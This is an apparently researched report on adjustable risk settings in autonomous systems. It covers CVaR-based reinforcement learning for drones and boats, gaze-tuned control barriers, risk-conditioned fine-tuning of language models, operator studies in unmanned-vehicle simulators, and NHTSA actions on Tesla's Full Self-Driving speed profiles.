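| α = 50% | 66% | 28% | 9.5 seconds |
| α = 100% | 57% | 41% | 8.1 seconds |
| ART-IQN | 70% | 15% | 11.8 seconds |

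With the most cautious fixed setting, the drone collided about as rarely as it did with ART-IQN, but it ran out of time on roughly a quarter of its flights. In 15 flights with a real drone, ART-IQN never crashed and was 15% to 20% faster than the controller with α fixed at 10%. With α fixed at 100%, the drone crashed in 5 of 15 flights. None of the controllers could get out of a U-shaped obstacle, and adjusting α doesn't help when the system has never learned the manoeuvre it needs.

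Lin, McConnell and Englot (2023), in *Robust Unmanned Surface Vehicle Navigation with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, use a cruder rule based on distance. They set α for a simulated boat to the distance to the nearest obstacle divided by 10 metres, capped at 100%, so α is 50% at 5 metres. In the harder of two tests, with strong unseen currents, the boat reached its goal in 81% of 500 runs, against 78% for the best fixed setting, a gap small enough to be chance. The test also showed that a lower α is not always safer in practice. A fixed α of 25% did worst, at 60%, because the boat kept so far from obstacles that it left the test area in 29% of runs.

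A system can also find a good α by trial and error. Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained several control policies for a walking robot, each at a different α. On unfamiliar ground, the robot tries them in turn, records how well each performs, and increasingly uses the one with the best record, adjusted for how few trials each has had. It settled on the best policy within two minutes. This is fine when a fall does little harm, but a vehicle carrying a casualty can't experiment for two minutes.

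Zeng and Dixit's robot picks the α that earns the highest average reward, so its caution protects against mismatches between the simulator and the real ground. A commander who lowers α because the cargo is a wounded soldier, by contrast, expresses a preference about outcomes. An automatic rule can detect how slippery the ground is, but it can't account for the cargo's value unless someone builds that into the reward.

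### The argument against reading risk off one gauge

In *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (November 2026), Zhang, Chang and colleagues object to rules that set α from a single indicator. A boat's sonar may return the same picture in calm water and in a strong current that the boat can't sense, so a rule based on distance sets the same α in both. They also object to α itself because it discards information. In the five-return example, a choice at α = 20% ignores four of the five returns. Also, control policies trained with one α per practice trip have no training on changes to α partway through a trip.

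Their training method puts random weights on the parts of the return distribution and draws new weights at every decision. The randomness is strong at first and fades during training. At run time, the software considers every weighting within a set distance ρ (rho) of equal weights. It scores each action by its lowest average return under any of these weightings, then takes the action with the highest score. In the worst weighting, the weight on a return shrinks exponentially as the return improves, much as entropic risk exaggerates bad outcomes.

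They tested this on simulated boats and drones. These are the shares of successful trips in the hardest boat test, over 150 layouts:

| Rule at run time | Ordinary IQN training | Preference-augmented training |
|---|---|---|
| α = 25% | 17.3% | 8.7% |
| α = 50% | 43.3% | 82.7% |
| α = 75% | 67.3% | 81.3% |
| α = 100% | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| α from the spread of returns (the ART-IQN rule) | 65.3% | 72.0% |
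| α from distance to obstacles | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| Worst-case weighting | not tested | 86.7% |

The ART-IQN rule did worse here than leaving α at 100%, although it had done well on the drone it was designed for. That supports the argument that such rules don't transfer well. But most of the improvement comes from the new training, which raises success from 73.3% to 82.7% with α at 100%. The worst-case weighting adds another four percentage points, a gain too small to distinguish reliably from luck with 150 layouts.

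In the indoor drone test, the new method succeeded on 84.3% of flights, against 70.2% for the best ordinary baseline. Its collision rate was 7.0%, against 6.2% for the baseline. The gain came from fewer flights running out of time.

The method also still has a risk setting, ρ. At ρ = 0 it is risk-neutral, and a larger ρ makes it more cautious. For small ρ, an action's score is roughly its average return minus √(2ρ) standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues chose ρ = 0.005 for the boat, which subtracts a tenth of a standard deviation, and ρ = 0.0001 for the drone, which subtracts about a seventieth. The drone was therefore almost risk-neutral, which probably explains why the worst-case weighting barely beat α = 100% indoors. They kept both values fixed throughout testing and left online adjustment of ρ and trials on real robots to future work.

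### A fixed boundary and an adjustable approach

α affects which dangers a system will accept. A control barrier function leaves a forbidden region exactly where it is and limits how fast the system may approach it. The engineer defines a quantity h that is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge, such as the distance in metres to a minefield. The controller must then always satisfy

ḣ ≥ −γh

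where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and γ (gamma) is the adjustable setting. In words, the closing speed may be at most γ times the remaining distance. With 50 metres left, a vehicle may close at 5 metres per second if γ = 0.1 and at 20 metres per second if γ = 0.4. At the edge, h is zero, so the permitted closing speed is zero whatever the value of γ. Software usually enforces the condition as a filter: it takes the command that the pilot or planner wants and finds the closest one that satisfies the inequality.

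A higher γ gets the vehicle there sooner and is just as safe in the model, but it leaves less margin for errors in the model. A vehicle that follows the limit all the way in has to brake at γ²h. At 50 metres, that is 0.5 m/s² for γ = 0.1 and 8 m/s² for γ = 0.4, which is close to the most a car can manage on a dry road. On a wet road, the vehicle can't brake that hard, so the higher setting puts it in the minefield. This makes γ a risk setting, even though changing it never moves the boundary.

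*Attention-Tunable Safety Barriers for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Specialized Aviation Missions* (Jimenez Cortes, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) adjusts γ according to where an operator is looking. Participants sat in a mock aircraft cabin and searched a patch of sea for hostile ships while an autopilot flew. Each hostile ship could damage the aircraft within a zone around it. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the participant was looking. γ rose steadily while they looked at the main display and fell while they looked anywhere else. It started at 0.1, the value the ordinary barrier used, and could rise to 100 times that.

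The reasoning is that an attentive operator can catch problems, so the autopilot can afford to fly faster and closer. Each of the 21 participants flew with three autopilots, at two levels of difficulty:

| Autopilot | Average mission time | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 229 seconds | Frequent, especially on the harder missions |
| Barrier with fixed γ | 367 seconds | Almost none |
| Barrier with γ tied to gaze | 241 seconds | Almost none |

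The fixed barrier made missions 60% longer and the adjustable one only 5% longer. However, the experiment doesn't show that attention contributed to this difference. The adjustable γ could never drop below the fixed one, so the adjustable barrier was always at least as permissive. A fixed barrier with a higher γ might have done as well, but Jimenez Cortes and colleagues didn't test one. Where someone looks is also an imperfect measure of what they notice. The system treated a glance out of the window or at the radio panel as inattention, although the task required participants to report ships by radio.

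### The same idea applied to text

A language model can also take α as an input. Developers commonly fine-tune these models with a reward model, a second program that scores responses. Maximizing the average score can leave a few very harmful responses among many good ones, so earlier work maximized the average score of only the worst fraction α of responses to each prompt. That required a separate model for every α.

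In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (September 2026), Liu, Wu and colleagues trained one model to cover the whole range. They kept most of the model's parameters the same at every setting and added five small sets of adjustments, which a small network mixes according to α. In the main experiments, on a 70-million-parameter model, these additions made the model only about 1% larger. They trained at α = 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, then tested at the values in between.

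One test scored how harmless the responses were. Each figure is the average over the worst share α of responses, and higher is better:

| Model | α = 20% | α = 40% | α = 60% | α = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
| A separate model trained for each α | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| One model trained only at α = 10% | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| One model trained only at α = 90% | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
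| Original model, with α stated in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.46 | 1.63 |

The adjustable model nearly matches the separately trained ones at settings it never saw in training. Stating α in the prompt of a model with no risk training hardly works. But the model trained only at α = 10% is almost as good as the adjustable one in every column. Caution barely lowers performance on this test, so there is little reason to make it adjustable. Adjustability is worth having only where caution does lower performance. In another test, which rewarded positive film reviews, the permanently cautious model scored 0.79 at α = 80% and the adjustable one scored 0.90, though results varied a lot between training runs.

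Liu, Wu and colleagues describe choosing α for a given use as an open calibration problem and don't say how to do it. They also warn that someone could raise α to make a model less careful. For medical, legal and emergency uses, they recommend restricting users to a permitted range of α that developers have validated, and logging every choice.

### Changes in mid-manoeuvre

A vehicle can't change its speed or position as quickly as software can change a setting. Suppose a vehicle is approaching a minefield at 20 metres per second with 50 metres left, which γ = 0.4 allows, and the operator lowers γ to 0.1. The limit at that distance is now 5 metres per second. Even braking at 8 m/s², the vehicle needs about 2.2 seconds to comply with the rule again, and it covers half the remaining distance in that time. Until then, no available command satisfies the condition, so software that searches for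 one won't find it.

Something similar happened in the flight simulator, where nearly all the damage with either barrier occurred when a participant picked a new destination while flying at full speed along the edge of a danger zone, and the software failed to find a valid command. Those participants were changing the goal, but a sudden change of setting can cause the same failure.

One remedy is to change the setting gradually, as Jimenez Cortes and colleagues do by treating γ as a quantity with its own rate of change. The change must be slow, though. If the vehicle is 50 metres away and already closing at the maximum allowed speed, it needs an additional 5 m/s² of braking for every 0.1 s⁻¹ that γ falls each second. A more reliable procedure is to check that the vehicle can comply with a new setting from its current position and speed, and to delay the change until it can.

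Even a change that is physically possible can be a bad idea. If the supply vehicle is most of the way across the exposed ground when the dispatcher lowers the risk setting, turning back may leave it under observation for longer than finishing the crossing would. A planner that compares the remaining routes accounts for this, but a fixed rule such as "avoid open ground at low settings" does not. Learned control policies need training on such mid-trip changes, which is why Zhang and colleagues vary the weights within each training trip.

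### Plans that reverse themselves

A plan can also fail when the setting stays the same. Suppose the supply vehicle has to cross a river, and there is a 20% chance that the bridge is down. If the bridge is up, the trip takes 30 minutes. If it is down, the vehicle can take a detour, for a total of 90 minutes, or ford the river, for a total of 60 or 100 minutes with equal probability. The setting is α = 20%.

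Before departure, the worst 20% of trips are exactly those on which the bridge is down. Fording averages 80 minutes on those trips and the detour takes 90, so the best plan is to ford. The vehicle reaches the river, finds the bridge down, and recalculates with the same α. The worst 20% of fordings take 100 minutes, so the detour looks better. The vehicle abandons a plan that was correct by its own standard, even though the plan already allowed for the bridge being down.

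In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) work through a case of this kind and describe two solutions. One is to keep the standard set at the start and adjust α along the way to match it. In their example, α goes from 10% at the first step to 100% at the second. In the river example, it goes from 20% to 100%, because a vehicle facing a broken bridge is already in the worst 20% of trips and should minimize its average time from there.

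The other solution is to nest the calculation, applying CVaR at each step to the CVaR of the next. Nested plans never reverse themselves, but *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) notes that the caution compounds. At α = 50%, the nested plan is calculated as if the worst half of outcomes occurs at every step. If each step is an independent coin toss, the chance of ten bad steps in a row is 1 in 1,024, so a setting that looks moderate produces an extremely cautious plan.

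Many learned controllers do neither and pick the action with the best tail average at each step. According to *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024), Lim and Malik proved by counterexample in 2022 that this rule may not find the best plan under either standard. Their fix adds a variable that tracks the trip so far. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) explains why a popular fix, adjusting α step by step, can still return a suboptimal control policy.

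The drone flights show that controllers with this flaw can still work well. But a controller that reapplies 5% at every step is not planning for the worst 5% of trips, so the operator can't interpret the setting that way. Committing to the original standard would fix this, though it is awkward to combine with a setting that people may change during the trip. It is probably cleanest to treat a new α as starting a new trip from wherever the vehicle is.

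### Toggling and stale settings

Automatic rules can also switch back and forth. With the distance rule and the five-return example, the choice flips when the nearest obstacle is 6.3 metres away. A boat at 6.4 metres goes fast, gets closer, slows down, drifts out again and speeds up. Noise in the distance sensor alone could flip the choice several times a second, and the boat may end up doing worse than if it had stayed at either speed.

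Engineers usually handle such toggling with two thresholds. The boat might slow down at 6 metres and speed up again only beyond 8. Engineers can also require each setting to stay in force for a minimum time. Zeng and Dixit do this by running each control policy for a full episode before switching. The gradual ramp in the flight simulator serves the same purpose, since some participants constantly glanced back and forth.

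All of these remedies delay changes, including urgent ones. With the parameters that Jimenez Cortes and colleagues used, γ changes by 0.5 per second, so it takes about 20 seconds to fall from its maximum to its minimum. For much of that time, the aircraft flies under a permissive barrier with nobody watching the display. It would be safer to let the setting fall as quickly as the vehicle's brakes allow and rise slowly.

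A lost radio link can leave an old setting in force for much longer. Suppose a dispatcher allows a high risk so that the supply vehicle can reach a casualty, and the link then drops. Once the medics unload the casualty, the emergency is over, but the vehicle drives home empty across the exposed ground because nobody can lower the setting.

Vallon and Borrelli (2021) solve a closely related problem in *Data-Driven Strategies for Hierarchical Predictive Control in Unknown Environments*. Their controller steers toward a series of target regions that a learned model suggests. When the model is too uncertain to suggest a new target, the controller keeps using the earlier ones for a limited number of steps. A separate safety controller then takes over until the model suggests a new target. Vallon and Borrelli prove that the system will always be in a state the safety controller can handle, because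 every target region consists of such states.

A risk setting could expire in the same way, after a fixed time or at the end of the mission phase that justified it. Vallon and Borrelli let the designer relax the target regions with a risk level between 0 and 1, but the proof guarantees a safe fallback for every target only at 0. A system running at a high-risk setting may therefore have no safe fallback when the setting expires.

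The designer also has to decide which setting the system falls back to when it loses communications. Stopping is a reasonable default on a quiet road but dangerous in view of enemy drones. When the robot carrying a wounded soldier near Pokrovsk lost communications, switching to the most cautious setting might have left them both in the open. The operator should choose the fallback for each phase of the mission before departure.

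## How operators use adjustable settings

An operator who chooses a fallback before departure has time to think. Changing a setting during a mission is harder, because the operator has other work to do and the orders may have just changed. Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested how people handle such changes in a simulator at MIT. Thirty people, nearly all students, each supervised an armed aircraft, an unarmed aircraft, a helicopter and a boat. They had to find ten hidden targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones.

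### One planner, three kinds of control

A planner divided the tasks among the vehicles, and the operator accepted, rejected or modified its plans. The operator also had to identify each target and approve every weapon launch.

Ten people had a planner with a fixed objective. The other 20 could change the planner's objective by switching five goals on or off: covering new ground, carrying out searches the operator had requested, tracking known targets, destroying hostile targets, and saving fuel. Ten of them could switch on only one goal at a time, and ten could switch on any combination. The planner gave a weight of 1 to each goal that was on and 0.05 to each that was off, except for destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of 0 when off. With even a small positive weight, the planner might have scheduled a strike whenever the armed aircraft had no higher-value task.

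Each participant flew two 20-minute missions. In one, the orders throughout were to track every target found and destroy the hostile ones. In the other, new orders arrived by text every five minutes. The first orders were to cover as much ground as possible, and the second were to search two particular areas, with tracking known targets as a second priority. Both forbade all strikes. In the third set of orders, strikes ranked third, behind tracking and saving fuel, and in the last set they ranked first.

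These are the average results for the mission with changing orders:

| Measure | Fixed planner | One goal at a time | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area covered | 59.5% | 61.1% | 62.7% |
| Targets found | 90% | 91% | 89% |
| Time that targets were tracked | 87.5% | 85.0% | 88.5% |
| Time the operator was busy | 44.9% | 45.8% | 40.8% |
| Targets found in the first 5 minutes | 5.8 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
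| Time to answer a question just before minute 4 | 21.8 seconds | 8.9 seconds | 8.8 seconds |
| Operator's rating of own performance, out of 5 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| People who destroyed a target while strikes were forbidden | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Clare found no significant difference between the groups in overall performance or in utilization, the share of time the operator was busy. But each group had only ten participants, and they varied so much that a comparison of two groups would reliably detect a difference in area covered only if it was about 15 percentage points or more.

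The people who could choose only one goal found more targets in the first five minutes, probably because they had to commit to a single goal. With only "cover new ground" switched on, the vehicles put little effort into following targets they had already found. People who could combine goals could also have switched on only that one, but some may have left others on.

The slow replies suggest that people with the fixed planner had less attention to spare. They may have been busy rejecting forbidden strikes, since reply times didn't differ significantly between groups in the mission that always allowed strikes.

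The people who could combine goals gave themselves the highest ratings for performance and confidence, although they did no better overall. An operator's confidence in a control is therefore weak evidence that the control improves the mission.

### The forbidden strikes

All ten operators with the fixed planner had to cancel at least one strike it proposed while orders forbade strikes, and nine had to at least twice. Operators in the other two groups, who could switch off the goal of destroying targets, cancelled only one strike in total. Switching off that goal stopped the planner from proposing strikes. An adjustable objective can therefore keep a planner's proposals consistent with new orders, so the operator doesn't have to correct them by hand.

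But three of the ten people who could choose only one goal destroyed a target during the ban, and nobody in the other groups did. This could be due to chance, since if all 30 people had been equally likely to make this mistake, the three who made it would have been in the same group about 9% of the time.

The control is a more likely cause of the violations. The second set of orders contained a first priority, a second priority and a ban, and a control that holds only one goal can't express all three. People with this control changed the goal an average of 28.3 times per mission, compared with 12.4 times for those who could combine goals. The orders changed only three times in one mission and never in the other, so most of the goal changes were attempts to get a better plan from the planner. Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012), in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned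 Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, conclude that the extra switching probably led to the violations because it created more chances for error.

The ban depended on the same control as the preferences. Selecting "destroy hostile targets" raised that goal's weight from 0 to 1, and nothing else in the software enforced the ban. The operator still had to approve each launch, but three people approved a forbidden strike. Operators with the fixed planner caught every forbidden strike, perhaps because they had learned to expect them. Those with an adjustable planner rarely saw one and may have assumed that any strike it proposed was allowed. A safer design would enforce the ban separately, so that changing the goal couldn't override it.

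### How far the results carry

The fixed planner was at a disadvantage because nobody could update it with new orders. An interface fault made this worse. The button for cancelling a strike also relabelled the target from "hostile" to "unknown", and many people did not change the label back once the orders allowed strikes. Clare therefore left the fixed-planner group out of the comparison of targets destroyed in that mission.

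Clare also ran about 36 statistical tests, enough for about two to look significant by chance. At a threshold that allows for this, the early-target result is no longer significant and the difference in reply times is barely significant. There is much stronger evidence that people with the single-goal control changed it more often.

More importantly for risk settings, participants changed the weights on goals but never set a limit on the chance of losing a vehicle. The experiment therefore shows how people handle a control when orders change, but not how much danger they would accept. It also assumed perfect sensors. *Mixed-Initiative Strategies for Real-time Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, Macbeth and Cummings, 2012) reports outdoor flight tests of a similar scheduling system, in which uncertain conditions and vehicle failures also affected performance.

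### People leave a dial near where it starts

Clare had let people choose only on or off, partly because of anchoring, the tendency to adjust a number too little from its starting value. A later experiment with the same simulator found a similar pattern. *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) gave 29 people a dial that set how often the software prompted them to look at a new plan. They could choose any interval from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off. Each person completed three 15-minute sessions, each with a different starting interval.

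| Starting interval | People who never changed it | Median interval at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 of 29 | 30 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 13 of 29 | 45 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 8 of 29 | 68.5 seconds |

People used the dial in 62% of sessions, changing it about 2.4 times on average when they did. It seems to have helped them manage their workload, because the starting interval made no significant difference to how busy they were. In an earlier experiment without a dial, more frequent prompts made people busier.

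People found the fewest targets when the interval dial started at 30 seconds, even though they could have changed it immediately. The reason is unclear, because they looked at new plans about equally often whatever the starting interval. The prompts themselves may have distracted them.

People may take more care with a risk setting than with a setting for prompts. But if they treat the two the same way, whoever chooses the risk setting's starting value will often decide how much risk the vehicle takes. That person should choose the starting value as carefully as the limits of the permitted range.

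### Whether people understand what they are setting

In the 2010 experiment, 97% of participants said they understood the changes in orders and how to adjust the system to follow them. But 3 of the 20 people with an adjustable planner thought it favoured some goals over others, although every selected goal had the same weight. One participant wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." The planner may in fact have favoured some goals. If switching plans can change the score for area by 0.5 but the score for fuel by only 0.05, area will affect the choice of plan much more than fuel, even at equal weights.

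An earlier study, described by Clare and colleagues, did let people put a weight on risk. Forest and colleagues asked six people to plan missions for several unmanned aircraft and told them to maximize the value of the targets and minimize mission time. On those two measures, the best plans came from an interface that did not let people change the weights. Participants said afterwards that they had chosen their own risk tolerances and considered other factors, so the scores can't show whether they used the controls badly or sensibly gave up some target value for safety. Participants gave the highest ratings to the interface with the most control.

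People can at least tell a few broad settings apart. In *Analysis of Truck Driver Behavior to Design Different Lane Change Styles* (2020), a simulator study of automated trucks, 12 truck drivers could distinguish aggressive, medium and conservative lane changes, and rated all three acceptably safe overall. However, the traffic was simple, and drivers who recognize a style as aggressive may not know how much more often it leads to a crash.

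Copying how much risk the operator takes when driving may not avoid the problem. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), people riding in a simulated car on rural roads preferred a passive style to a replay of their own driving. The passive style combined gentle acceleration with a strong reaction to oncoming traffic. Their comfort also varied with the situation, so one preferred style may not suit a whole trip.

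### Trust, losses and time pressure

Operators can take on more risk without changing a setting. In *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022), people landed a drone with help from a software assistant. As their confidence in it grew, they flew faster and descended more aggressively, and some said they became "reckless". The average landing error rose from 8 to 11 centimetres, and four of the five failed assisted landings were among each person's last four. Without the assistant, people improved with practice. A new risk setting may therefore look safer in a short trial than it will be once operators rely on it.

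Training can counter some of this. Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015), in *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that people who often played video games were more likely to trust the automation too much. Before the mission, the researchers shaped people's expectations of the automation, a technique called priming. Gamers primed to trust the automation less performed 10% better than those primed to trust it more.

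People may choose a dangerous route because they make a random error, misunderstand their surroundings, or see the danger and accept it. Suresh, Martínez and colleagues (2023), who studied how people choose paths in risky environments, note that earlier work attributed poor choices to the first two. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020) tested a robot that allows for people's attitudes to risk. Participants built towers with it after learning from experience how often each type collapsed. The robot predicted their actions better, finished sooner and moved its arm less than one that assumed people choose the best option apart from random errors.

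A drone experiment in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) measures belief and behaviour separately. Participants steer a simulated drone around obstacles while it drifts unpredictably, and some trials are more urgent than others. After each trial, participants rate the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers infer their strategy from the flight path. An operator who flies boldly may need better information if they rate the danger as low, but more information may not change their behaviour if they rate it as high, because they have already accepted the risk.

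Time pressure can change how people weigh losses. *Tempus Fugit* reports two experiments with gambles in which hurried people became more cautious when they could only lose, but their caution did not change when they could only gain. When both were possible, they became more averse to losses and also keener on gains, depending on how the experimenters framed the gamble. The results suggest that people under time pressure care a lot about their overall chance of breaking even.

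Suppose a load of drinking water is due at the outpost in 12 minutes. Route A would get it there on time, and route B would be two minutes late but much safer. The delay would do no harm, but a hurried dispatcher who treats the deadline as the break-even point may choose A anyway.

People also typically take more risk after losing money and less after winning it. Porcelli and Delgado found that acute stress made people take more risk when facing losses, the opposite of what time pressure did in *Tempus Fugit*. It is therefore hard to predict whether a stressed dispatcher will raise or lower a risk setting after losing a robot. These experiments also involved money, whereas the dispatcher is risking an employer's equipment or someone's life. A reasonable precaution is to have a second person approve any increase in risk soon after a loss, as long as this doesn't delay an urgent rescue.

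### Named modes or numbers

Named modes suit the way many operators think. Clare and colleagues cite work by Hanson and colleagues in which people planning routes for unmanned aircraft thought more about overall goals and tactics than about numerical optimization. A mode called "casualty evacuation" would probably mean more to them than a setting of α = 40%. A named mode can also set several things at once, such as a 2% limit on losing the vehicle, a much lower limit on hurting bystanders, and a ban on entering the village.

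The single-goal control in the 2010 experiment was in effect a set of five named modes, and all three violations happened with it. Four of the ten people who used it complained in writing that they could choose only one priority. Modes work badly when orders combine goals that the designer put in separate modes. Clare suggests testing controls that let people rate each goal as high, medium or low, or rank the goals.

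The best compromise is probably a short list of modes with the numbers visible under each one. Operators could then pick a mode quickly, and trained operators could adjust a number within the permitted range. Each mode's limits should be written out in full, because two people may understand "cautious" very differently.

### Showing the consequences first

A preview lets the operator see what a change would do before making it. In the MIT simulator, when the operator asked the planner to add a task, a display compared the current plan, the planner's proposal and the operator's modified version by the area each would search and the share of tasks each would complete. Those summaries couldn't show that a strike was forbidden, and the orders arrived as text in a separate chat window. A preview needs to show both how a plan would perform and any rule it would break.

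The preview for a risk setting should show how outcomes would change. In the three-route example, an operator using route B who raised the limit on the chance of loss to 1.9% would see "same route". At 2%, the display would show "4 minutes sooner, 17 more losses per 1,000 trips". This would help an operator who doesn't understand the scale, and would show sudden jumps that aren't visible on the dial.

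The preview should also show how uncertain the estimate is. Bush and Wang's planner calculates a range for a route's chance of success, because its map of the danger is uncertain. A dispatcher might accept a 2% risk that scouts have recently checked, but send another scout if the true figure could be from 0.5% to 10%.

### Returning to a default

If people tend to leave a dial near where they found it, a high risk setting should expire even when the radio link is working. The software should warn the operator beforehand, since a vehicle that suddenly becomes cautious may stop or turn back for no obvious reason. It should also let the operator extend the high setting by giving a reason, which it should log.

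The arrival of new orders is a good time to reset a setting. In the 2010 experiment, the software could have switched off strikes whenever orders arrived and made the operator switch them back on. This might have prevented some of the violations, though not any in which the operator later selected the wrong goal. Resetting on a short timer would be worse. The dial experiment suggests that frequent prompts can hurt performance, and an operator who has to renew a setting every 30 seconds will probably start doing it without looking.

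## Driving modes on public roads and who bears the risk

On public roads, the operator of an adjustable system is often an ordinary driver, and the risk falls on everyone nearby. The best-known example is Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD steers, brakes and changes lanes on any type of road, but the driver has to watch it and be ready to take over.

### What the modes change

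Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the Model 3 owner's manual, lists five speed profiles:

| Profile | How the car drives |
|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | At or below the speed limit |
| Chill | In slower lanes, with minimal lane changes |
| Standard | At normal speed, matching the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Faster, with more frequent lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, with more frequent lane changes |

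The driver can switch profiles while the car is moving by rolling a button on the steering wheel. The profile affects how fast the car goes and how often it changes lanes to gain speed. The software also uses the posted limit, the speed of nearby traffic, navigation data and records from other Teslas.

Only the description of Sloth mentions staying within the speed limit. The descriptions of the other four give no numbers, so a driver who moves from Hurry to Mad Max doesn't know how much faster the car will go or how much more dangerous it will be. Tesla's manual for older Model S cars describes three profiles and a separate "Max Speed Offset", which the driver sets as a percentage. A driver can check a percentage against the speedometer much more easily than a label like "Hurry".

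A speed profile is the closest thing to a risk setting that most drivers will ever use, but it isn't strictly one, because it fixes a driving style and the risk still depends on the road. The Standard profile on a wet street lined with parked cars may be more dangerous than Mad Max on an empty motorway.

The cautious default also offers limited protection, because the car reuses the driver's chosen profile on the next drive. People in the MIT dial experiment often left a setting as they found it, so someone who chose Mad Max when late for a flight may still be using it on the school run the next morning.

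Waymo, the leading operator of driverless taxis, doesn't let passengers choose a driving mode. A passenger picks the destination and can ask the car to pull over, but the company decides how assertively the car drives. In 2025, Waymo made its cars more assertive, whether or not their passengers were in a hurry. This arrangement leaves fewer behaviours to test and makes it obvious that the company chose them.

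Putting the same software in every car also spreads mistakes across the fleet. Koopman and Widen (2024) warn in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that this creates a common cause of failure. For example, a faulty update could lead to a cluster of severe crashes. A bad choice by one Tesla driver, by contrast, affects only the people near that car.

### What regulators have found and what others have alleged

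The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, has dealt with several complaints about whether Teslas obey traffic law, only some of which involve an adjustable setting.

| Date | Action | Vehicles | Conduct | Link to a driver's setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Recall | 53,822 | Rolling through stop signs | Documented |
| February 2023 | Recall | 362,758 | Four kinds of possible traffic violation | Documented for one of the four |
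| October 2025 | Investigation | 2,882,566 | Mainly running red lights and entering opposing lanes | None shown |
| October 2025 | Questions about Mad Max | Not stated | Speeding | Alleged on social media |
| October 2026 | Petition under review | About 1,000 | Speeding in active school zones | None shown |

The clearest link is in Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). From October 2020, a Tesla running the test version of FSD could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour. It did so only if someone had enabled the function in the FSD profile settings, every road into the junction had a limit of 30 miles per hour or less, visibility was good, and no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists were nearby.

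The software was working as designed. Tesla had in effect made its own exception to the stop-sign rule and let drivers switch it on. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, the company decided to disable the function with a software update. Tesla knew of no collisions, injuries or deaths related to the function.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) describes concerns NHTSA had raised about how FSD handled late yellow lights, stop signs, changes in the speed limit, and turn-only lanes. For speed-limit changes, the report lists the driver's speed offset as a possible contributor, along with the signs the car detects. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but issued a recall anyway. It had found 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries or deaths. The recall establishes that the setting could contribute to a violation, but not how often it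 did.

The largest case is the investigation NHTSA opened on 7 October 2025. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reported incidents, with 14 crashes or fires, 23 injuries and no deaths. In six crash reports, a Tesla using FSD ran a red light and collided with another vehicle. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there.

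NHTSA wrote that it had identified incidents in which FSD's own commands led to violations, which goes beyond repeating drivers' complaints, but it hasn't found a defect. The agency is investigating in particular whether FSD acts so unexpectedly that the driver has no time to step in.

The opening document doesn't connect the violations to a speed profile. Mad Max can't have caused the incidents that prompted the document, because Tesla released that profile about nine days after it, promising "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than HURRY" in a note quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. Carrier Management (2025) reported that NHTSA then contacted Tesla separately about Mad Max, after some drivers wrote on social media that cars in this mode may exceed the speed limit.

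By December 2025, the investigation covered 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks Tesla for 33 facts about each incident, including the software version, the map version and whether the owner had bought FSD or was on a free trial. It doesn't ask for the speed profile, but investigators may still get it because they also asked for vehicle logs and any other material details.

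The answers have been slow to arrive. In January 2026, Tesla told NHTSA (2026) that it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day. In March, NHTSA (2026) gave the company until 13 April to answer a question about changes to its software. The investigation was then still a preliminary evaluation, an early stage. NHTSA has upgraded a separate investigation into FSD's performance in poor visibility to an engineering analysis, a later stage.

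The newest case concerns cars with no driver to choose a profile. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records petition DP26010, which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and NHTSA lists no crashes. NHTSA opened the file on 9 October 2026, which committed it only to evaluating the claim. It had not decided whether to grant the petition four days later, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026).

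If the robotaxis did speed, an aggressive setting is only one possible cause. The software might have missed a sign or not known that the school zone was active. Claims Journal had reported in September that a Belgian safety group found Tesla's supervised system often misreads speed limits. Such an error can make a car speed even in Sloth mode, for example if it reads a limit of 20 as 50.

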